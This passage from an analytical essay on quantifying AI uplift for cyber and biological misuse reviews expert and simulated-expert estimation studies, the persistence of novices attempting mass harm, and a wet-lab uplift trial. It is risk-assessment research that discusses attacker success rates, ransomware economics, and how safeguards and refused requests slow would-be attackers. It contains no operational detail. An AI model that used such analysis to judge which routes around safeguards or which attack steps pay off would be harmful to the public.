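SaferAI, the research organisation that ran this workshop, later applied the same method to whole attacks. It asked 43 experts to take part in the study for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed. They considered an organised criminal group that attacks small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The experts estimated ten quantities, such as the number of groups and the chance of success at each step, for five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates in each of the two rounds of the IDEA protocol, giving four numbers and a written reason for every estimate.

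The workload may explain some odd answers. One expert gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer at all five levels for one quantity. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew that most colleagues disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, because an expert who disagrees with the group may have better evidence.

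SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. In seven of them, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected yearly damage. The damage was higher still for a system that could solve every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws. Weaker attackers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. No single factor among the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack was the main source of uplift across all scenarios. SaferAI warns against using the exact figures for decisions, partly because human experts estimated the effects of AI in only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, it used language models instructed to answer as specialists.

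In two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts wrote that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the mean even if the median does not fall. The boatbuilding teacher whose 80 percent range was 1 to 25 percent, with a median of 5 percent, had a log-normal mean of about 11 percent. If her median with AI rose to 6 percent but her range narrowed to 3 to 12 percent, the mean would fall to 7 percent. The calculated number of boats would fall, although she thinks AI helps. An analyst can catch this error by comparing the medians as well as the means.

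In SaferAI's test, one reviewer objected to all three falsified figures, but these were baseline estimates for a ransomware scenario, not estimates of the effect of AI. Two of the false figures were too high, and the reviewer called both "a little high". The third put the chance that attackers could collect a victim's files at 25 percent instead of 90, and he replied that he wouldn't expect this step to be a significant obstacle. The published log covers only the falsified figures, so it's unclear how often he objected to genuine ones. A reviewer who called every figure a little high would have caught two of the three. He could also compare the baseline figures with attacks he knew about, which nobody could do for an AI system that did not yet exist.

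### Who receives the help

In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey, which Righetti drew on for his baseline, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent. Their median rose to 1.5 percent if an AI system matched a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory questions.

The median of a group's estimates can rise fivefold even if most of its members expect no change, so this result doesn't show that the typical expert thinks AI makes an epidemic five times as likely. Suppose three experts give baselines of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 percent, and only the first changes her estimate to account for AI, raising it to 1.5 percent. The median goes from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, although two of the three think AI makes no difference. To find the typical expert's view of AI, an analyst should divide each expert's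 estimate with AI by that expert's baseline, then take the median of those ratios.

None of these studies gives a human panel's estimate for novices as Clymer and colleagues define them. Murray and colleagues asked about a cybercrime group, and SaferAI's human panel considered an organised cybercrime group. The epidemic question was not limited to lone actors, so an expert could attribute the whole increase to trained biologists. It also combined the number of attempts with their chance of success, but only the chance of success belongs in the time-cost curve.

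Of the attackers in SaferAI's scenarios, the hobbyists who send fraudulent emails are the most like novices. Their scenario had the largest proportional increase in risk from the AI systems of October 2025. But its estimates come from simulated experts, and the harm is financial loss, not mass death.

The workshop gives no reason to prefer any one of three ways to apply its estimate of AI uplift for criminals to novices, and the results differ by up to a factor of about 15. In the workshop, the most capable AI raised a criminal group's mean chance of success from 25 to 58 percent. If a novice's baseline is 1 percent, adding the same 33 points gives 34 percent. Multiplying the baseline by the same ratio, about 2.3, gives 2.3 percent, while multiplying the odds by the same factor, about 4, gives 4 percent.

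The direction of the correction is also unclear. One participant thought the easiest puzzle tested skills a criminal group with a 25 percent chance would already have. A novice lacks those skills, so even a fairly weak AI system might help a novice more than it helps the group. But if using AI well is itself a rare skill, as Group B argued, a novice would benefit less from the same system than the group would.

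### From a test score to a person's success

An expert who estimates a person's chance of success from a benchmark score has to judge what the score shows about the system, whether the ability carries over to the real task, and whether the person could use it. She can be wrong about any of these.

The score itself can be misleading. Murray and colleagues' participants pointed out that a puzzle may take a long time because it is tedious or requires one obscure piece of knowledge. Group A's average estimate was slightly lower for the two-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one, and one member described the longer puzzle as more tedious and less creative. In SaferAI's ransomware study, estimates rose more steeply with difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. SaferAI could not tell whether this was because BountyBench's real flaws are better evidence about real attacks or because the five chosen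 tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

Even an AI system that could do the real task might not enable a novice to do it. The novice has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the advice. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI tools gave novices incorrect advice that an experienced person might have noticed.

Modest AI help at every step can also raise the overall chance of success as much as a large improvement at one step. Suppose an attempt has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success if the previous ones succeeded. The overall chance is 6.25 percent. Raising one step to 100 percent would double the overall chance to 12.5 percent, while raising every step to 60 percent would increase it to about 13 percent. An expert who looks only for the one step that AI transforms could therefore miss the effect of smaller improvements across all the steps.

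Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and argue that building more hacking puzzles will not close it. They recommend trials that compare people with and without AI. SaferAI agrees that such trials are better evidence, but objects that they are expensive and measure only the systems that exist when they run. By contrast, a mapping from benchmark scores to success can be applied to a future system on the day it is tested. This helps if the mapping is roughly right, but so far the only evidence for it is the judgement of small panels, one of which split into two camps. A sensible compromise would be to run a few trials and check which camp's reasoning predicts the results.

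### When a system has already passed

The conditions in these studies soon stopped being hypothetical. AI systems from early 2025 solved about 20 percent of Cybench, and by October 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55 and 60 percent. An AI system had met the virology condition by the time the epidemic survey appeared. Developers have since released stronger systems, so SaferAI's "state of the art" results now describe attackers with outdated help. Its estimates for AI that solves every task are probably closer to the present, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, its human experts disagreed most about these estimates.

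Once a system meets the condition, an expert's conditional estimate should in principle become her estimate for the present. If she said 0.3 percent without the capability and 1.5 percent with it, she can't keep quoting 0.3 percent after a system has passed the test. She could still reasonably revise the 1.5 percent. If she had expected no system to pass the test for many years, the early pass may mean that the test was easier than she thought and a weaker sign of practical help. Experts who revise their estimates for this reason should explain what they have learned about the test, because otherwise they could dismiss any inconvenient result.

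The wording "the hardest task it can solve" can also be wrong for a system that solves every puzzle in a benchmark, because the system may be able to solve much harder ones. If more capable AI always helps attackers more, the experts' highest estimate is a lower bound for such a system. SaferAI's models also leave out any new defences that organisations adopt in response to AI, and these defences would reduce the risk by an unknown amount.

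### Simulated experts

SaferAI used language models because its nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well enough to give them. It wrote profiles of five specialists with different backgrounds and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. SaferAI instructed the model to analyse the benchmark task, set a lowest and highest plausible value, criticise its own reasoning and then give a final estimate. In an earlier version of the instructions, SaferAI also told the model that it had been overconfident in the past. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

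On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and in some cases the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that AI would help less if it could solve a hard task than if it could solve an easier one, which contradicts the question's statement that the system can solve the easier tasks too. The humans avoided this contradiction, possibly because they saw all the tasks at once.

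Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They adapted the profiles from SaferAI, whose cyber models Fritz had also worked on. They ran panels of five simulated experts on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and used another language model as the mediator between rounds. Repeating Murray and colleagues' workshop with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. The panels saw the scores of several AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and predicted the score of one that the researchers had left out. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. Memory does not seem to explain the results on Cybench, the benchmark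 most likely to have been in the language models' training data, because their errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall its scores without any context.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell to −0.22 and −0.40. Uninformed guessing produces a negative correlation in this test because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so someone who always guessed that average would guess low when the answer was high. The panels improved mainly when they learned which AI agents they were judging, so they were using what they knew about those agents.

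This is good evidence that language models can predict how well an AI system does on puzzles, but we can infer little from it about whether they can predict how much that system helps a person, which is the difficult part of the human experts' task. The panels were also less reliable about their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

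### Whether agreement with humans shows accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with three human panels. In the repeat of the malware workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from Group A's, while Claude Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away and generally higher. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart. When people disagree this much, a simulated panel can easily be close to some of them. SaferAI's simulated experts had earlier tended to agree with the more cautious humans, so estimates from different language models have now supported both sides of the dispute.

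For the ransomware scenario, the panels mostly agreed with the human experts on probabilities but not on counts. The table shows the median estimates for the most capable AI system and the totals calculated from them.

| | Criminal groups | Yearly attempts per group | Total yearly attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
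| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

One language model's estimate of the total is about four times the baseline, and the other's is 79 times. Their written reasons do not explain the difference. Both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but in the first round one panel set the limit at about 2.7 times the current number of groups and the other at about 18 times. A reviewer who reads such reasons may be reassured that the panel considered the right factors, but still can't tell whether it gave them the right weight.

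Five profiles on one language model are also not equivalent to five experts. In the first round of this comparison, estimates from different profiles on the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average, while estimates from the same profile on two language models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Close agreement among a developer's five simulated experts would therefore mostly reflect their shared language model and give little reason for confidence in the estimate. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging confidence by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between language models.

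In one of Lorenz and Fritz's cases, a change in wording brought the simulated and human experts into agreement. The human experts' briefing sheet stated that 30 percent of ransomware victims pay, and that those who pay give an average of $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across successful attacks. Eight of the ten simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the humans started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz changed the question to ask only about victims who pay, the simulated experts also started close to $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz treat this as the intended reading, but the original question, taken literally, supports the lower figure. Because the new agreement came from changing the question, it is not evidence of better judgement.

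In one panel, the mediator's summary made the problem worse. The only Claude Opus 4.1 profile that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, on the grounds that it was an outlier. Human Delphi panels can fail in the same way. But the case also suggests that simulated panels could be useful for finding ambiguous questions before human experts spend time on them.

The third comparison was about melting ice sheets and sea levels, on which a panel of 22 specialists published estimates in 2019. For 2050 with strong warming, both language models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' figure of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The study was public before the developers trained either model, so the model panels had a better chance than usual of matching the specialists' answers.

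Even if a language model's estimates matched the experts' perfectly, this would show only that the model can reproduce expert opinion. Language models learn from the papers and reports that experts write and read, so they are likely to share the experts' mistakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and proposes publishing predictions of trial results before the trials take place. It also identifies a prediction that security companies could check against their records: once AI solves all of BountyBench, each ransomware group should carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. But if attacks increased, it would be hard to show that AI was the cause, because AI systems and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

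Simulated panels are therefore most useful when human experts have already answered similar questions and the answer is a probability. The length of a novice's attempt meets neither condition. It has no natural upper limit, and the language models' estimates differed most for quantities like that.

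## How long a novice would keep trying

An attempt can end because the novice succeeds or because they stop trying, so "how long an attempt takes" can mean two different times. The time to success is how long a person would need if nothing made them stop, and it is infinite for people who would never succeed. The giving-up time is how long they would continue without success before they lost interest, ran out of money or got arrested. An attempt succeeds if the time to success is shorter than the giving-up time. The time-cost curve describes how the time to success varies among novices, and the effort distribution describes how the giving-up time varies.

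Nobody can observe both how long a person needs to succeed and how long that person would keep trying, because the attempt ends at whichever comes first. A builder who launches a boat after six months might have persisted for two years, and one who quits after six months might have finished a month later. Suppose 600 beginners try to build a boat, and half need 6 months while half need 18. In each half, a third would give up after 3 months, a third after 12 and a third after 24. Then 200 people finish after 6 months and 100 after 18. The finishers took 10 months on average, less than the 12-month average for all 600, because the slow builders were more likely to quit. The attempts last 8 months on average, less than the 13-month average giving-up time, because some people finish before they would have given up.

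Attempts at large-scale harm almost never succeed, so nearly all of them end when the person gives up or is stopped. If anyone knew how long these attempts lasted, the data would be a fair guide to how long people try before giving up, but would provide hardly any evidence about how long success takes.

Experts also need to know whose persistence they are estimating. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. If 1,000 people start and 950 stop within two weeks, there are 50 attempts, and the effort distribution should describe those 50 people. Multiplying 1,000 attempts by the success rate of the 50 would overstate the risk twentyfold. Combining 50 attempts with a distribution that covers all 1,000 starters would understate it twentyfold, if nobody succeeds within two weeks.

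### How well people predict the time a task takes

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. When asked to assume that everything went as poorly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days on average, and just over half still took longer than they had predicted.

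Even the 55.5-day figure is too low as a time to success, because it leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, when the researchers stopped keeping records.

The students' predicted times still had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, so the students who expected to take longest generally did. Experts might likewise be right that one task takes a novice longer than another, but wrong about how long either takes. Such estimates would be good enough to rank two safeguards, but not to place a point on the time-cost curve.

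In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues had students record their thoughts while predicting when they would finish their work. Most described how they would do the work and hardly mentioned how long similar work had taken before. Asking them to recall past assignments didn't help. They acknowledged that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish the next assignment much earlier. The bias disappeared only when students also had to imagine how problems they had met before could delay the new assignment. Their predictions were then too long as often as they were too short, but they were no closer to the truth.

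#### Judging someone else's time

An expert on novices is predicting other people's time, which people can overestimate even when they underestimate their own. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students information about someone who had been set a computer assignment, including that person's own prediction and deadline, and asked when the person would finish. The people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, and were about four times as likely as the people doing the assignment to mention problems that might come up. An expert who makes the observers' mistake would draw the time-cost curve too low and understate the risk.

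However, these observers were students judging other students, whereas a virologist has skills that a novice lacks. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* describes how people's own knowledge consistently biases their estimates of what others know. In its four experiments, participants studied the answers to trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know them. An earlier paper from Carnegie Mellon University is closer to the present problem. According to a summary by Think Insights, a business advice website, the paper found that experts underestimated how many errors novices would make and how much time they would need. This account is second-hand, so it is better evidence for the direction of the experts' error than for its size.

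The two findings are compatible if the direction of the error depends on the gap in skill between the estimator and the novice. Someone who does the task daily may start from her own speed and adjust too little, while someone at the novice's level may think mainly of what could go wrong. If so, a panel of virologists would tend to underestimate how long novices need to succeed, and a panel of superforecasters might overestimate it. Student assignments are too weak a basis for correcting either panel's answers.

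In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of technical success after six months was 3.5 percent. If the respondents underestimated the time needed by a factor of 1.64, as the thesis students did, the true chance would be about 1.4 percent. If they overestimated it by a factor of 1.25, as the observers did, the chance would be about 4.4 percent, roughly three times as high. Both figures use straight lines between the survey's points for three, six and twelve months.

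#### Evidence from software projects

The longest record of people predicting how long technical work will take comes from software. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* found that 60 to 80 percent of projects overran their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30 to 40 percent. It contrasts this with a much-quoted figure of 89 percent for cost overruns from the Standish Group, a consultancy. Jørgensen's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014) puts the average at around 30 percent and finds little change since the 1980s. Software estimates apparently improved little over thirty years, even though the outcome of every project was known. Experts on novices who attempt mass harm never learn the outcomes, so there is less reason to expect their estimates to improve.

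Software projects overrun by 30 percent on average, but they vary widely and a few overrun by far more. One reason is that there is a limit to how much faster than planned a task can go, but almost no limit to how much slower. This matters when an expert estimates an attempt step by step. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write in *Time Predictions* that "two plus two is usually more than four" when people predict time. Suppose a project has four steps, each of which takes one month with a probability of 60 percent and four months otherwise. The most likely time for each step is one month, so an expert who adds up the most likely times gets four months. But the project takes four months only 13 percent of the time, and the average is 8.8 months.

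Software developers who claim to be 90 percent sure of an estimated range usually make it much too narrow, and many remain overconfident after repeated feedback. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg propose basing the range on the errors in earlier estimates instead of the estimator's sense of certainty. For example, if nine out of ten past jobs took between 0.8 and 2.5 times the estimate, a new estimate of four months gets a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 10 months. They demonstrated the method on data from 145 pieces of software work.

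Nobody has the records to do this for novices' attempts at mass harm. A developer could approximate it by asking experts to predict how long novices need for harmless laboratory or computing tasks, then measuring the times. The developer could use the ratios of actual to predicted times to decide how much to stretch or shift the experts' other estimates. Unlike the four missing theses, participants who never finish would have to stay in the calculation, because leaving them out would make novices look faster than they are.

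### What security estimates measure

Computer security is one of the few fields in which researchers have asked experts directly how much time an attacker needs. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, asked how long professional testers would need to find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. They described 16 types of project, which differed in whether each of four security measures was in place, and used Cooke's classical model to combine the experts' answers. The combined estimates implied that two weeks of testing were enough for a 50 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in every type of project, and that one ordinary working week was enough for a 95 percent chance in some. Each measure increased the estimated effort, but none made a striking difference.

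These answers are points on a time-cost curve, but only for professionals and for one technical step. *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery* (Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad, 2013), a related study, also specified the attacker, the kind of flaw and the defences. A question about novices needs the same detail. It also needs a way to convert estimates for professionals into estimates for novices, which is harder than it looks because novices can be worse in two ways.

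Novices may be slower than professionals, or most of them may be unable to do the task at all. Both possibilities can be compared with a professional who works at a steady rate of discovery and has a 50 percent chance of success after two weeks. If novices are ten times slower, each has a 13 percent chance after four weeks and a 50 percent chance after twenty. If one novice in ten is as good as the professional and the others will never succeed, the average chance is 7.5 percent after four weeks and 10 percent after twenty. The two assumptions give fairly similar estimates for novices who quit after a month, but the estimates differ by a factor of five for those who continue for twenty weeks. An expert asked only about the shorter attempt might not notice that she had to choose between the assumptions.

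Measured times can replace some of this judgement. *Practical Experimentation as a Tool for Vulnerability Analysis and Security Evaluation* describes controlled intrusion experiments, in which people try to break into a system while researchers collect data on their effort. The aim is to estimate how much effort a typical user would need. Like the laboratory trials, these experiments can show how quickly participants succeed but not how long they would have kept trying on their own.

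Human completion times reported with AI tests also need careful interpretation. For the hacking puzzles in Murray and colleagues' workshop, the experts saw the fastest human team's time, which can be much shorter than a typical time. If 100 teams had a median time of ten hours, with the middle 80 percent taking between about 3 and 36 hours, the fastest would probably need about 50 minutes. Teams that gave up have no recorded time. An expert who takes the fastest time as typical would underestimate how hard the puzzle is for almost everyone.

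Records of real breaches have a different gap, since they can miss the time attackers spend preparing. Dark Reading's *Attacker Dwell Time Still Too Long, Research Shows* cites an annual report on data breaches in which 87 percent of compromises took minutes or less, measured from the attacker's first action against the victim. The time spent gathering intelligence or otherwise preparing could not be determined. If an attacker spent five months learning and five minutes breaking in, these data would show a five-minute attack and omit the five months that the effort distribution is meant to cover.

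### What known cases reveal about persistence

The time past attackers spent planning shows only the minimum time they would have kept trying. Someone who prepared for four months and then carried out an attack stopped planning because they were ready, and might otherwise have continued for longer. Most attacks with guns or simple explosives also take less preparation than the routes to mass harm considered here, so even a complete list of their planning periods would be weak evidence of who would still be trying after a year.

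The most direct evidence would come from people who gave up, such as the plotters in START's database who dropped an unconventional weapon and planned a conventional attack instead. They kept their aim but perhaps lost patience with the method. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt by its route, so each such switch ends an attempt. Measuring how long people stayed committed to violence would therefore overestimate how long they persist with one difficult method.

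Known cases are also a biased sample, because longer attempts are more likely to be noticed. Suppose 800 attempts would last one month and 200 would last a year, and the police discover 1 percent of the attempts still under way each month. They would find 8 of the short attempts and about 23 of the long ones. The long attempts would then be a fifth of all attempts but about three-quarters of the known cases.

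The same files would understate how long each persistent person would have kept trying. The police would stop attempts that would have lasted a year after about six months on average, and nobody would know how much longer they might have continued. In this example, the average duration in the files is about 5 months, which is too high, because all attempts would average 3.2 months if left alone. With other numbers, the average in the files could be too low. To correct for both effects, an analyst would need to know how the chance of discovery changes with time, and that would also have to come from experts.

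Righetti's figures imply that about 9 percent of science graduates who try would keep trying for a year. In those figures, the graduates who try for that long have a 7 percent chance of success, compared with an average of about 1 percent, and account for 63 percent of the successes. If the true share were 3 percent, the average chance of success would fall to about 0.6 percent, and if it were 27 percent, the average would rise to about 2.2 percent. An expert would need an unusual kind of evidence to rule out either share.

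Novices might persist longer than an observer who counted their failures would predict. In research on planning by Buehler and colleagues, students attributed their past late finishes to temporary outside events specific to the occasion, so they saw little reason to expect another delay. A novice who likewise treats each failure as bad luck may think for a year that success is a month away. This is speculation, since students can't easily give up on a compulsory assignment, and a novice who has missed every target might just as well become discouraged.

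### Why the two times belong in one question

Suppose a panel of laboratory scientists estimates novices' chance of success after a month and after a year, and a panel of terrorism researchers estimates how many novices stay that long. If ability and persistence go together, combining their answers gives the wrong result even when both panels are right. In this invented example, half of novices are able and half are not:

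| | Success after one month | Success after one year | Stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able half | 1% | 4% | One year |
| Less able half | 0.1% | 0.4% | One month |
| Average | 0.55% | 2.2% | Half at one month, half at one year |

The able half have a 4 percent chance of success and the others 0.1 percent, so the true average is 2.05 percent. The scientists, asked about novices in general, correctly answer 0.55 percent for a month of trying and 2.2 percent for a year. The terrorism researchers correctly answer that half stop after a month and half after a year. An analyst who combines these answers gets 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 2.2, or 1.375 percent, about a third below the true average.

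The size of the error has a simple form. Let *g* be what a person gains by staying for the whole year, which is 3 percentage points for the able and 0.3 for the others. Let *s* be 1 for a person who stays and 0 for one who leaves. The error is the covariance of the two:

mean(*g* × *s*) − mean(*g*) × mean(*s*) = 1.5 − 1.65 × 0.5 = 0.675 points

If how long novices kept trying had nothing to do with their ability, the covariance would be zero and the separate estimates would give the right answer. If the able half left after a month, perhaps because they understood how hard the task was, and the others stayed for a year, the true average would be 0.7 percent, and the separate estimates would overstate it almost twofold.

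Experts would still face a problem if they described the people who actually last for each length of time. In the example, they would put the chance of success at 0.1 percent after one month and 4 percent after a year, and the calculation would give 2.05 percent. The curve would then rise fortyfold, mostly because of a change in who is being described, since no individual's chance rises more than fourfold.

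That becomes a serious problem when a developer uses the curve to work out the effect of safeguards. Suppose the figures in the table are chances with an unguarded AI assistant, and safeguards set each novice back eleven months, ignoring the option of working without the assistant. An able person who stays for a year then makes one month of progress and has a 1 percent chance of success, so the average over all novices is 0.5 percent. Clymer and colleagues' method moves the points on the curve eleven months to the right. Applied to the fortyfold curve, it gives everyone who stays for a year the same 0.1 percent chance as the people who would have quit after a month, so the average is 0.05 percent, a tenth of the true figure. The curve for novices in general gives 0.275 percent, which is closer but still understates the risk.

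A similar mistake can occur in the simulation of a sudden safeguard failure. Clymer and colleagues assume that how fast a user's chance of success rises depends only on the current chance and the AI system in use. In the example, a less able novice has a 0.4 percent chance after a year, while an able one reaches 0.4 percent within the first month. The simulation would give both the same prospects from that point on.

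A safer approach is to keep the groups separate until the end. A facilitator could ask the whole panel to describe two or three kinds of novice. For each kind, the panel would estimate how many of 1,000 would still be trying after one, three, six and twelve months, and how many would have succeeded by each date if nobody had stopped. The analyst would then calculate the risk for each kind and add the results. Righetti does part of this by separating people by education, but people with the same degree still differ in ability and patience. The survey's 7 percent estimate for a year of work may refer to a typical graduate or to the unusual graduate who would choose to spend a year on it. If respondents had the typical graduate in mind, and those who keep trying are more capable than that, his 1 percent average is too low.

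#### When help changes who stays

The panel should also explain why able people keep trying longer, because the effect of an AI system depends on the reason. They may be more patient, or they may continue because their early work succeeds, while others quit because theirs fails. Both explanations fit the table equally well.

Suppose an AI assistant raises the success rates of the less able half to those of the able half, whose own rates stay the same. If the less able are impatient by nature, they still leave after a month, now with a 1 percent chance of success. The average rises from 2.05 to 2.5 percent, an uplift of 0.45 percentage points. If they used to leave because nothing worked, they may now stay for the year and have a 4 percent chance. The average then rises to 4 percent, an uplift of 1.95 points, which is more than four times as large.

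The separate averages don't give a cautious answer here either. They rise from 1.375 to 2.5 percent, an uplift of 1.125 points. That is two and a half times the true figure if persistence stays fixed, and only a little more than half of it if persistence changes. A developer couldn't make the estimate conservative without deciding which explanation to believe.

Novices in RAND's cybersecurity trial gained most on the opening questions, which gives some reason to take the larger figure seriously. But the effect of encouragement depends on which novices the assistant persuades to continue. If it made the less able half stay for a year instead of a month, without improving their chances at any point, the average success rate would rise only from 2.05 to 2.2 percent. If the more able half were the ones leaving after a month, the same encouragement would add 1.5 percentage points.

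Safeguards may make some novices give up earlier. A novice who spends months rewording refused requests sees no progress on the project itself, and some people will stop sooner than they would over an ordinary technical setback. Clymer and colleagues' model counts the time lost to refusals but not the people who quit because of them. In the example with the eleven-month delay, if refusals drove away half of the able novices in the first weeks, the average success rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. To include this effect, a developer would need to know how many people stop trying after a refusal. Tests with hired red teamers are a poor source for that number, because a tester who gives up loses the bonus, and Clymer and colleagues advise developers to replace contractors who perform much worse than the rest.

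## How the estimates compare with what was later measured

Nobody has measured how long a novice would keep trying to cause mass harm, but one trial has measured part of a novice's chance of success, and 77 people forecast its result. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 76 novices internet access, and gave another 77 novices both internet access and the leading AI models, without the models' filters against biological misuse. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions, a stocked laboratory and as many attempts as they liked. They had no written procedure and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. Five of the 76 novices without AI completed all three tasks, as did four of the 77 with it.

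In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast both success rates before they knew the result. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcome. It also includes the figures Hong and colleagues used to plan the trial, which drew on pilot tests and expert advice.

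| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| 95 percent interval | 3–14% | 2–13% | 0.2–2.6 |

With so few successes, the true rates remain uncertain. The median forecast of 12 percent for the internet group is compatible with the data, since a true rate of 12 percent would produce five or fewer successes about 9 percent of the time. The forecast of 27 percent for the AI group is not compatible, since four or fewer successes would then have had a one in a million chance. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, so few successes would occur only about once in 280 trials.

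The evidence about the ratio between the two groups is much weaker, and the ratio's interval includes every ratio in the table. This matters to a developer that takes its baseline from another source and multiplies it by an estimate of uplift. The virologists' estimates were furthest from the measured success rates, but their medians imply that AI multiplies success by 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated in a later analysis. That may be luck, because there were only 17 virologists, and someone who expects 30 percent to succeed without AI has little room to predict a large ratio.

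The superforecasters' lead over the virologists is also uncertain. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75 percent of the samples, so the order may have differed in up to a quarter of them. But the virologists' high forecasts fit the earlier finding that experts underestimate how many errors novices make.

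### Where the novices failed

Hong and colleagues' planning figures were close for one of the three core tasks and far too high for the other two. They had assumed that 53 percent of people without AI would succeed at growing cells, and 55 percent did. For joining DNA, they had assumed 58.5 percent, and the result was 18 percent. For producing the virus, they had assumed 42 percent, and the result was 12 percent. They still write that people grew cells much more successfully than anticipated, perhaps with the common belief in mind that this task depends on skills learned from a mentor.

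Hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle in the DNA task than it first seemed. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for the task, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which put the success rate for the hands-on part at 21 percent (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues then read the participants' laboratory notebooks and found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29).

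The 41 percent probably overstates how well the others would have done had they chosen correctly, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. But choosing the pieces is done on a computer, and the AI models often gave wrong advice about it. A forecaster could have been right about novices' manual skill and still predicted too many successes by assuming the AI's advice would be correct. The forecasts in the table cover only final completion, so we can't tell from them what forecasters believed about manual skill and what they believed about the AI's advice.

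The trial also provides a measured example of steps that aren't independent. The published ratios and differences imply that 26 people across both groups completed the DNA task and 23 produced the virus. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 4 people would have managed both, but 9 did. Even though the correlation is much weaker than in the example of the handy boatbuilders, multiplying the two success rates would have given less than half the true rate of completing both.

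### How much the AI helped

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues decided after seeing the data to pool the results of all five tasks in the trial. The two non-core tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring an amount of RNA. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill, they estimated that AI multiplied success on the core tasks by 1.32 (95 percent range 0.69 to 2.35) and would multiply success on a new, similar task by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

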